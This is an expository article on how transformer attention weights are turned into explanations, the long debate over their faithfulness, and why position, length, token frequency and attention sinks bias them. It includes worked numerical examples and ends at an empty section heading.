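# Correcting attention-based explanations for position, length and token-frequency biases

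## What is an attention weight, and how does it become an explanation?

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a transformer draws on one word of a text when processing another. An attention-based explanation uses these weights to show which parts of an input mattered for the model's output. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. Since then, people have looked at the weights directly, usually as a coloured overlay on the text, and fed them to classifiers that try to catch a model's mistakes. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights should count as explanations at all. A narrower problem is that the weights respond to a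 word's position, the length of the text and how common the word is, and several lines of research now try to correct for these influences.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and supplies information about word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Residual connections add the input of each step to its output, so a token's vector keeps much of its earlier content alongside the information it receives from other tokens.

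The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head has its own learned parameters and therefore its own attention weights. The encoder of the 2017 translation model, the half that reads the source sentence, had 6 layers of 8 heads. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters and 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads.

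### The formula, with numbers

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets the attention weight, and the value is what the second token passes on. For all tokens at once:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and d is the number of entries in a query or key.

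This example uses the text "The key turns", with d = 4 and invented numbers. The query of "turns" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) for "The", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "key" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "turns". Multiplying each key by the query, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 2, 4 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 1, 2 and 0. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that long vectors produce very large products, which leave the softmax with extremely small gradients and so slow training.

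The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The attention weights of "turns" are therefore 0.24 on "The", 0.67 on "key" and 0.09 on itself. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products. With values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), "turns" receives (0.33, 0.76). A large weight on a token whose value is close to zero would add almost nothing to the sum, and later layers transform the result further. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) therefore caution, in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output.

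Because the softmax divides by the sum, the weights in each row add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the other weights in that row. Suppose the score of "The" rises from 1 to 3 while everything else stays the same. The weight on "key" then falls from 0.67 to 0.26, although its match with "turns" has not changed. A low weight can therefore result from a poor match or from a high score on another token.

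Models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. "The" is the first token, so it gives itself a weight of 1. "Key" can attend to both "The" and itself, and a query of (0, 0, 1, 1) gives it the weights in the second row below.

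| Query token | on "The" | on "key" | on "turns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "key" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| "turns" | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Column average | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

### From millions of weights to one score per token

For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head of a causal model has 500,500 permitted weights, and the heads of Qwen3-8B together have some 577 million. Storing them also becomes a problem. Volodichev and colleagues put the memory for all weights at 152 GiB for an input of 8,400 tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual form of an explanation, which is far smaller, as one importance score for each input token. Somebody has to choose how to turn the matrices into that list, because the weights don't determine the method.

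One decision is whether to read rows or columns. A row shows what a single token takes in. Text classifiers such as BERT, which has no causal mask, place a special classification token at the front and compute their prediction from its final vector, so that token's row is the natural one to read. A text-generating model predicts each new token from the last position before it, so to explain why the model produced a certain word, one would read the row of the preceding token. Practice varies, and Volodichev and colleagues read the rows of the answer's own tokens.

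A column shows how much attention one token receives from all the others, and its average is the token's incoming attention. This can rank tokens differently from a single row, as in the table, where the last row ranks "key" far above "The" but incoming attention ranks "The" first. The ranking also depends on what the column's sum is divided by. Volodichev and colleagues divide it by the number of answer rows that can attend to the token. Applying the same rule to the whole table ranks "key" first, at 0.70 against 0.50 for "The". The attention mass of a group of tokens, such as a passage or an image, is the sum of the weights over the whole group.

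Averaging attention over heads is simple, but it blends heads that behave very differently. Some attend to tokens at a fixed distance, while others follow particular grammatical relations. The alternative is to select heads. For speech models, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports strong error detection from about 100 heads. A selection made for one model does not carry over to another. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, by computing an attention feature for every head on the same wrongly generated token. The correlation between heads with the same layer and number was 0.04.

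In the upper layers, each vector already mixes content from many tokens, so a weight on the position of "key" is no longer a weight on the word "key" alone. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to account for this mixing. Rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix W, forms A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, and multiplies these matrices across the layers. Each entry of the product is a sum over paths through the layers, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows for a three-token input.

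Suppose both layers of a two-layer model have the weights in the table. Content from "The" can reach "turns" in three ways: directly in the upper layer (0.12), through "key" (0.04), or directly in the lower layer, after which it stays with "turns" (0.07). The rollout score of "The" is the sum, 0.23. "Key" gets 0.47 and "turns" 0.30, so the residual connection has moved a lot of credit from "key" to "turns".

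Abnar and Zuidema checked rollout with an ablation on a small six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the final layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The gain was much smaller on a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. They compared both methods with importance scores from that model's gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

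Rollout also omits the values, the output projections, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward networks, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. They decline to treat rollout as an explanation of the complete model. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on models without a causal mask, and warned that with a mask it would favour the first tokens of the input.

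### The heat map, and what would make it a good explanation

Once every token has a score, the most common display is a heat map. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, describe it as a picture whose colours or shades show degrees of importance. Heat maps also work for images, where the tokens are square patches. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) applies rollout to an image model, takes the row of the classification token, and stretches its 14 × 14 grid of scores over the full image. Heat maps are easy to read and believe. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, note that heat maps are most persuasive when the examples happen to fit the story, even if nobody picked them for that reason.

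*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness in the way most later work follows. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative because of the word "sequel". A heat map that marks "terrible" is plausible but unfaithful, while one that marks "sequel" is faithful, even if it looks odd.

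An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reasons. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. They also expect that no method will be perfectly faithful, and want faithfulness graded by degree rather than judged as all or nothing.

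(The word has a second meaning. In work on hallucination, a "faithful" answer is one that stays true to the user's input, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much confusion to the overlap.)

Most tests of faithfulness are ablations, and Sun describes the two standard ones. The comprehensiveness test involves removing the highlighted tokens and checking whether the model becomes less confident in its prediction. The sufficiency test involves keeping only the highlighted tokens and checking whether the prediction stays the same. In the film example, deleting "sequel" should lower the classifier's confidence, and deleting "terrible" should not. Neither test is decisive, because a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's output may then change more because the input is unusual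 than because a particular word is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a set tolerance and the model's training covered the altered inputs. This standard is hard to meet for a model that someone else has already trained.

### Attention as input to a classifier

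The second use does not involve a human reader. A hallucination detector is a classifier that predicts whether a model's statement is false or unsupported by its input. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds one from attention weights alone. At each generation step, it computes each head's average weight per token on the supplied context and on the text generated so far. The lookback ratio is the first average divided by the sum of both. If 300 context tokens receive a total weight of 0.6 and 20 generated tokens receive 0.4, the averages are 0.002 and 0.02, and the ratio is about 0.09. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each step yields 1,024 ratios. The method averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and passes the averages to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that here learns one coefficient per head.

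Other detectors measure how a token's attention is spread across its row. Entropy is higher when the spread is more even. It is 0.83 for the "turns" row in the table, compared with 1.10 for a perfectly even spread over three tokens. Volodichev and colleagues also use the largest weight in the row and the effective support, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. The effective support for "turns" is 1.96, about the same as if it divided its attention equally between two tokens. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the mean and maximum of these entropies over a whole generated answer and again trains a logistic regression on them.

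The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector of false statements gives two false statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true statements 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. *HaloProbe* (2026), a study of models that describe objects missing from an image, reports 84.6% accuracy for a detector without informative features. Such a detector's AUROC would be no better than chance. The detector of Chuang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.91 on question answering and, without retraining, 0.85 on summaries.

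A classifier can predict well from features that would make a poor explanation. For example, if false statements tend to come late in an answer, any feature that varies with position will help identify them, whether or not it reflects how the model uses evidence. Position is then a confounder, a third factor that affects both the attention signal and the label.

Researchers have proposed corrections for three biases in attention weights: position, length and token frequency. A token may receive more or less attention because of where it stands in the text. In the extreme case it becomes an attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives much attention but contributes little content. The same sentence can receive different weights in a short document and a long one, and a long passage can receive more total attention than a short one that matters just as much. Common and rare tokens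 can receive different amounts of attention even when they are equally relevant.

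## How well do uncorrected attention weights explain a model's output?

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output began in 2019, mostly with models that were not transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text one word at a time and keep a running memory. Their LSTMs processed the text in both directions, so each word's vector could hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer weighted each vector, and the weighted sum went straight to the output layer. This is about the simplest case, because each text has one list of weights, with no heads or rows to choose between.

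### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word, and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They ranked words by each measure and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On IMDb film reviews, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

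When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews. They suspected that the LSTM had lowered the correlation because attention weights its vectors, which may each contain information from many words, while a heat map assigns each weight to a single word. They conceded that gradients are not a ground truth and that many irrelevant words can lower τ. But on nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

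They also expected different weights to produce different predictions. To check, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative review, the largest weight fell on "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, these weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste". For many texts, the adversarial weights were close to the maximum possible distance from the originals (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.69).

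The one clear exception was when a model recognised diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, where shuffling the weights often changed its output a lot. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that are almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify important inputs to the attention layer, a weaker requirement than identifying important words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked for a decision flip, a change in the predicted class. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted review ratings.

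In one design, the last attention layer weighted the sentences of a document. In 8.7% of cases on the Yahoo data, removing the top-weighted sentence flipped the decision and removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases. The top weight was therefore a better guide than chance, but in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the decision. This may be partly because several sentences in a question about sport, for example, can each reveal the topic.

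Serrano and Smith therefore removed inputs one at a time, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision flipped. For comparison, they also removed them in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In some models that attended to words, the decision flipped only after most of a long text was gone. It flipped sooner when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still without an encoder. Without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, which fits the suspicion about mixing.

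Setting a word's attention weight to zero does not delete the word, because an LSTM may already have copied its content into other vectors. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) instead remove the token from the input, on the grounds that the explanation is supposed to be about the token.

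### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so no trained attention layer had produced them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so other weights would probably give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

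They first checked whether the models needed attention by training LSTMs with uniform attention weights and comparing F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. On news articles, the score was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with uniform ones. On the diabetes data, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Shuffling weights that a model barely needs will change little. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from the later tests.

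Next they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. For diabetes-negative summaries, the weights differed a good deal between runs, so the adversarial differences there are less impressive. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the weights were fairly stable.

They also trained whole models as adversaries, to match the original model's predictions while moving the attention weights away from the original's. This partly worked. On IMDb, one such model reached an F1 of 0.906, as good as the original's, with an average divergence of 0.405 between the two models' weights. The weights were much harder to manipulate this way than the single-text searches had suggested.

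The last test imposed the weights on a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights mark useful words, they should improve this model's predictions.

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
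| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's attention weights outperformed those the simple model learned itself, though only barely on SST. The adversary's weights performed poorly on every dataset except the anaemia data. This is decent evidence that ordinary training puts weight on informative words, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be informative about the right answer without having driven the LSTM's own prediction. The trained adversaries don't settle faithfulness either. An adversary is a different network with different parameters, so each network's attention weights could correctly describe its own computation.

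### What carries over to transformers

The attention formula seems to matter little, since Jain and Wallace got comparable results with the transformer's scaled dot product and an older formula. The architecture matters much more. In a transformer, information can bypass any one head through other heads and the residual connections, so zeroing a weight may not change the output even if the weight described a real contribution. The percentages from 2019 therefore do not transfer to transformers. Decision flips are a poor measure for text generation because, as Serrano and Smith point out, almost anything might change the chosen word. An explanation can also fail because the heads were chosen or combined poorly, even when the weights are not at fault.

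The mixing problem carries over to BERT. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) traced how much each input token contributes to the vectors inside the model. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position shrank from layer to layer, although it usually remained the largest single contribution. There is therefore some basis for reading an upper-layer attention weight as a weight on the word at that position, but this reading becomes less accurate with depth.

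### A weight has no sign

Attention weights cannot be negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the model's output. Suppose a restaurant review praises the "good service" but calls the food "horrible garbage", and a classifier labels the review negative. A heat map of attention can show that both phrases were important, but not that "good service" counted against the label and "horrible garbage" counted for it.

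Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the input with the largest weight works against the model's prediction. They removed or masked that input and counted a violation if the model's confidence in its original prediction rose. They averaged over three ways of removing an input, to limit the risk that a model was merely reacting to odd-looking text. For raw attention, the violation rate was 31% on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images.

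Multiplying each weight by its gradient supplied the missing sign and cut the three rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the gradient's sign gave 16%, 18% and 27%, so the gradient's size also helps. Norm-weighted attention, which multiplies the weight by the length of the vector passed on, did badly because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Two of the visual question-answering models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were transformers, and raw attention had a violation rate of about 40% on LXMERT. Standard faithfulness scores such as sufficiency hardly differed between explanations that passed the test and those that failed it.

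Correcting attention weights for position, length or token frequency would not show whether a token was evidence for or against the output. A method that subtracts the expected attention can give a token a negative score, but that score means only that the token received less attention than expected.

### Heat maps and people

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people predict when a network will be right. They assigned 180 people without a background in the field to nine groups and showed them a network that classifies photographs of birds. Five groups saw heat maps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the predictions. The participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. The heat-map groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Groups that saw explanations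 based on concepts such as stripes, or on how an image would have to change to get another label, did better. These groups also rated their explanations as more useful, at 7.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the heat maps.

The study is narrower than its title suggests. It used VGG-16, which has no attention weights, and made its heat maps with gradients and similar methods, so it has no data on whether attention weights are faithful. The experiment is evidence that highlighting image regions does little to help people predict what a model will do. Even perfectly faithful attention weights might have the same problem when shown as a heat map.

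### Different weights, same output

The adversarial weights of 2019 came from a search, but Brunner and colleagues showed mathematically that a transformer head often has alternative weights that give the same output. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to three tokens whose values are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Its output is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15. Weights of 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01 also give 0.15. The second token's weight has more than doubled and the third token's has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the head passes the same output to the rest of the model.

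In general, let A be the matrix of weights and T the matrix of value vectors after the head's output projection. Another matrix Ã can be added without any effect if

$$(A+\tilde{A})\,T = AT, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \tilde{A}\,T = 0,$$

provided that each row of Ã sums to 0 and no weight becomes negative. Such changes always exist once the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one, apart from extreme cases in which nearly all the weight sits on a single token. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so the freedom begins at 66 tokens. A text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent directions in which a row of weights can move.

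Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the head must also be able to produce the alternative weights. Short key vectors restrict which score matrices are possible, so the head cannot produce some of the alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues still considered ordinary attention weights too ambiguous to interpret.

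The head did compute one particular set of weights, which anyone can look up, but some of the pattern in a heat map may have had no effect on the rest of the model. Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting that part and called the remainder effective attention. In the example, effective attention is 0, 0.03 and 0.06, which again gives an output of 0.15. The first token loses its entire 0.90 because its value is 0. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks on the marker that separates two sentences, and this peak disappears in effective attention. In tests on texts of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention differed more as the texts grew longer.

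Effective attention need not sum to 1 and can contain negative numbers. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, regard this as a serious defect because such weights are hard to interpret. Their "efficient attention" subtracts only the part of the weights that affects neither the head's output nor the sum of the weights. Any two sets of weights that give the same head output then have the same efficient attention, which removes the ambiguity. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is always a probability distribution.

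The three-token example refutes that claim. Only multiples of (1, −2, 1) can be added to the weights without changing the output or the sum. Subtracting the component in that direction from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 leaves about 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. These numbers sum to 1 and give an output of 0.15, but the last one is negative. Brunner and colleagues had considered much the same construction and set it aside because they did not see how to interpret it.

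Naim and Asher ran their experiments on the type of single-attention-layer model used in 2019, not on transformers. Replacing raw with efficient attention barely changed the predictions, as the algebra requires. They also report that original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention when their predictions are close. The algebra does not guarantee this, because a binary classifier reduces the head's output vector to one number, and different vectors can give the same number. Efficient attention removes one source of ambiguity, but a weight still cannot be read simply as a token's share of the credit for the output.

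### Attention patterns that predict without explaining

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that attention patterns cause the behaviour they help to explain. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring proper nesting. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which satisfy the first rule but not the second.

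Li and colleagues then searched, using only familiar strings, for heads whose attention from the final token separated the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, but only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. In a second experiment, 79 transformers turned English statements into questions, and a comparable attention pattern had a precision of 76% and a recall of 85%.

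Li and colleagues ablated the heads by forcing them to attend uniformly, then retested the bracket models, with mixed results. In models with one type of these heads, rule-following got worse, as expected if the heads helped. In models with another type it improved, so the attention pattern that predicted rule-following had been hindering it. In the question models, the ablation had essentially no effect. The effect also depended on the data, as uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on unfamiliar ones. Finding no effect on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a head has no function.

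The experiments use tiny models on artificial tasks, and the method requires many trained models to establish the correlation. Still, the results show that attention can predict a model's behaviour without faithfully explaining it, and prediction is enough for detecting errors.

### Bad weights or biased weights?

Most of these tests do not distinguish uninformative weights from informative but distorted ones. Suppose four words, in order, influence an output in the proportions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a bias towards early positions multiplies their weights by 8, 3, 1.5 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.36, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.18. Kendall's τ between weights and influence is −1, the worst possible score, yet dividing by the four position factors recovers the correct proportions exactly. Weights unrelated to influence would also score poorly, but dividing by position factors would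 not correct them.

The 2019 experiments did not hold position, length or word frequency constant. Shuffling the weights or making them uniform removes any preference for early words along with any preference for relevant ones. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison of random initializations, a position bias shared by all eight models would count as evidence of stability. Such a bias could improve even their guided model's performance, since that model has no access to word order and important words may tend to appear in certain positions.

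Brunner and colleagues came closer when they removed the peak in attention on BERT's separator token. However, their method filters out whatever does not affect a head's output, whether or not position caused it, and leaves in any bias that does affect the output. To distinguish weights that explain the output poorly from weights that are only biased, researchers have to estimate the bias, remove it and rerun the faithfulness test on the corrected weights.

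## Why does a token's position affect the attention it receives?

Knowing where position bias comes from helps in estimating it. Part of the bias is arithmetic and appears even when every token is equally relevant. Another part comes from attention sinks, which trained models develop largely because each row of attention weights must sum to 1. Word-order encoding and stacked layers add further biases, some toward early tokens and some toward recent ones.

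### Counting under the causal mask

Suppose a text has four tokens and a head attends uniformly, so that no token matters more than any other. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, the second divides its attention equally between the first two tokens, the third among the first three, and the fourth among all four.

| Query token | on token 1 | on token 2 | on token 3 | on token 4 |
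|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column average | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.0625 |

The column averages are the incoming attention, and the first token gets more than eight times as much as the last. In general, token j of n receives

$$a_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

In a text of 1,000 tokens, this gives 0.0075 for the first token and 0.000001 for the last.

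Early tokens receive more total attention because they appear in more rows and because the earliest rows have few tokens to share the attention. Volodichev and colleagues divide each column's sum by the number of tokens that can attend to it, which corrects only for the number of rows. The four averages become 0.521, 0.361, 0.292 and 0.250. Leaving out the early rows helps more, since the last two rows alone give each of the first three tokens an average of 0.292. The last row alone has no counting bias.

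*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses the same matrix to describe a model before training. The queries and keys are still random, so no token matches another especially well and the weights are close to uniform. Training changes the weights, but the mask stays in place, so the number of rows that can attend to a token still affects any average over rows.

### Attention sinks

The number of tokens that can attend to the first token cannot explain how much attention it gets in trained models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the average attention the first token received in texts of 64 tokens, where uniform attention would give it 0.07. They counted the attention heads in which this average exceeded 0.3, using natural text, random tokens and a single repeated token.

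| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The attention sink at the first token also appears in meaningless text, so it has little to do with that token's meaning. In three models, it disappears when all tokens are the same. These models encode only relative positions, so every token averages identical values and ends up with the same vector as the first. GPT-2 models add a different vector at each position, which keeps the first token distinct.

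Other tokens can be sinks too, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. In text-generating models, sinks are mostly first tokens, delimiters and words with little meaning. In BERT, they are the classification and separator tokens. In image models, they are often background patches.

The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which forces a head to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Attending to the start token therefore adds almost nothing to the current token's vector,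 so the head is effectively switched off.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's values are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which raises its attention scores more than the keys' short length lowers them.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink can be forced to form because attention weights must sum to one. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gave an ordinary token a sizeable weight where the output should be zero, that token's value would have to be close to zero. But the average at the trigger depends on the values of ordinary tokens, so they can't all be close to zero. The model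 can therefore safely put the weight only on the start token, which has no content.

A one-layer model with vanishing error must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer and at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink, by replacing the softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1. The task is artificial, so the proof does not show that language models in general need sinks. But Gu and colleagues trained language models of up to a billion parameters with unnormalised sigmoid attention, and no sinks emerged.

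Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also help by limiting how much tokens mix. Repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens more alike, and attention to a sink slows this down. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the start token. However, removing it may do other damage. In small models they trained with a fixed start token, removing the token eliminated the sink but also raised the loss (the prediction error) from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed start token formed a sink on whatever token came first.

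The better evidence for this benefit comes from models they trained on texts of different lengths. Models trained with 128 tokens of context formed almost no sinks, while those trained with longer contexts formed many and reached a similar loss. The evidence on model size is mixed. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.8 rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. Gu and colleagues compared five other families and found a clear increase with size in only one.

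Some tokens that look like sinks still contribute to the model's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as any token that attracts disproportionate attention, whatever it contributes. In the image model DINOv2-G, it reports one group of sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Another group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added much the same vector to many tokens. Setting the value vectors to zero made little difference for the first group but changed the model's final vectors for the second. Both groups would appear as the same kind of bright stripe in a heat map of attention weights, so deleting every stripe would sometimes delete a real contribution.

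### How GPT-2 builds its sink

The softmax explains why a sink is useful, but not how a model gives the first token such high scores. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how this happens in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. It also adds the same learned bias to every token's query.

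The first feed-forward network turns the first position's vector into one with three extremely large entries. In later layers, the key matrices turn these entries into a key that points in roughly the same direction as the query bias. Since every query contains the bias, every token gives the first position a high score.

Ran-Milo and colleagues checked each step by changing the model. They cut 300 texts to 40 tokens each and averaged the attention from tokens in the second half to the first token. They left out the early layers and the last layer, where sinks are weaker. If attention were uniform, this average would be 0.03.

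| Change to the model | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward networks skipped | 0.283 |
| Key-matrix columns for the three large entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

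The attention sink in GPT-2 therefore depends mainly on position and hardly at all on which token comes first. Several of the changes weakened the sink without removing it, so the circuit does not fully explain it.

This mechanism is also not universal. Many models have no query bias and still form sinks, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks and in ones without positional encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains sinks in all architectures. They did not trace the circuits of the other models, which might implement an equivalent mechanism with different components. But a correction that targets GPT-2's query bias cannot work on a model that has none.

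### Position and content as separate factors

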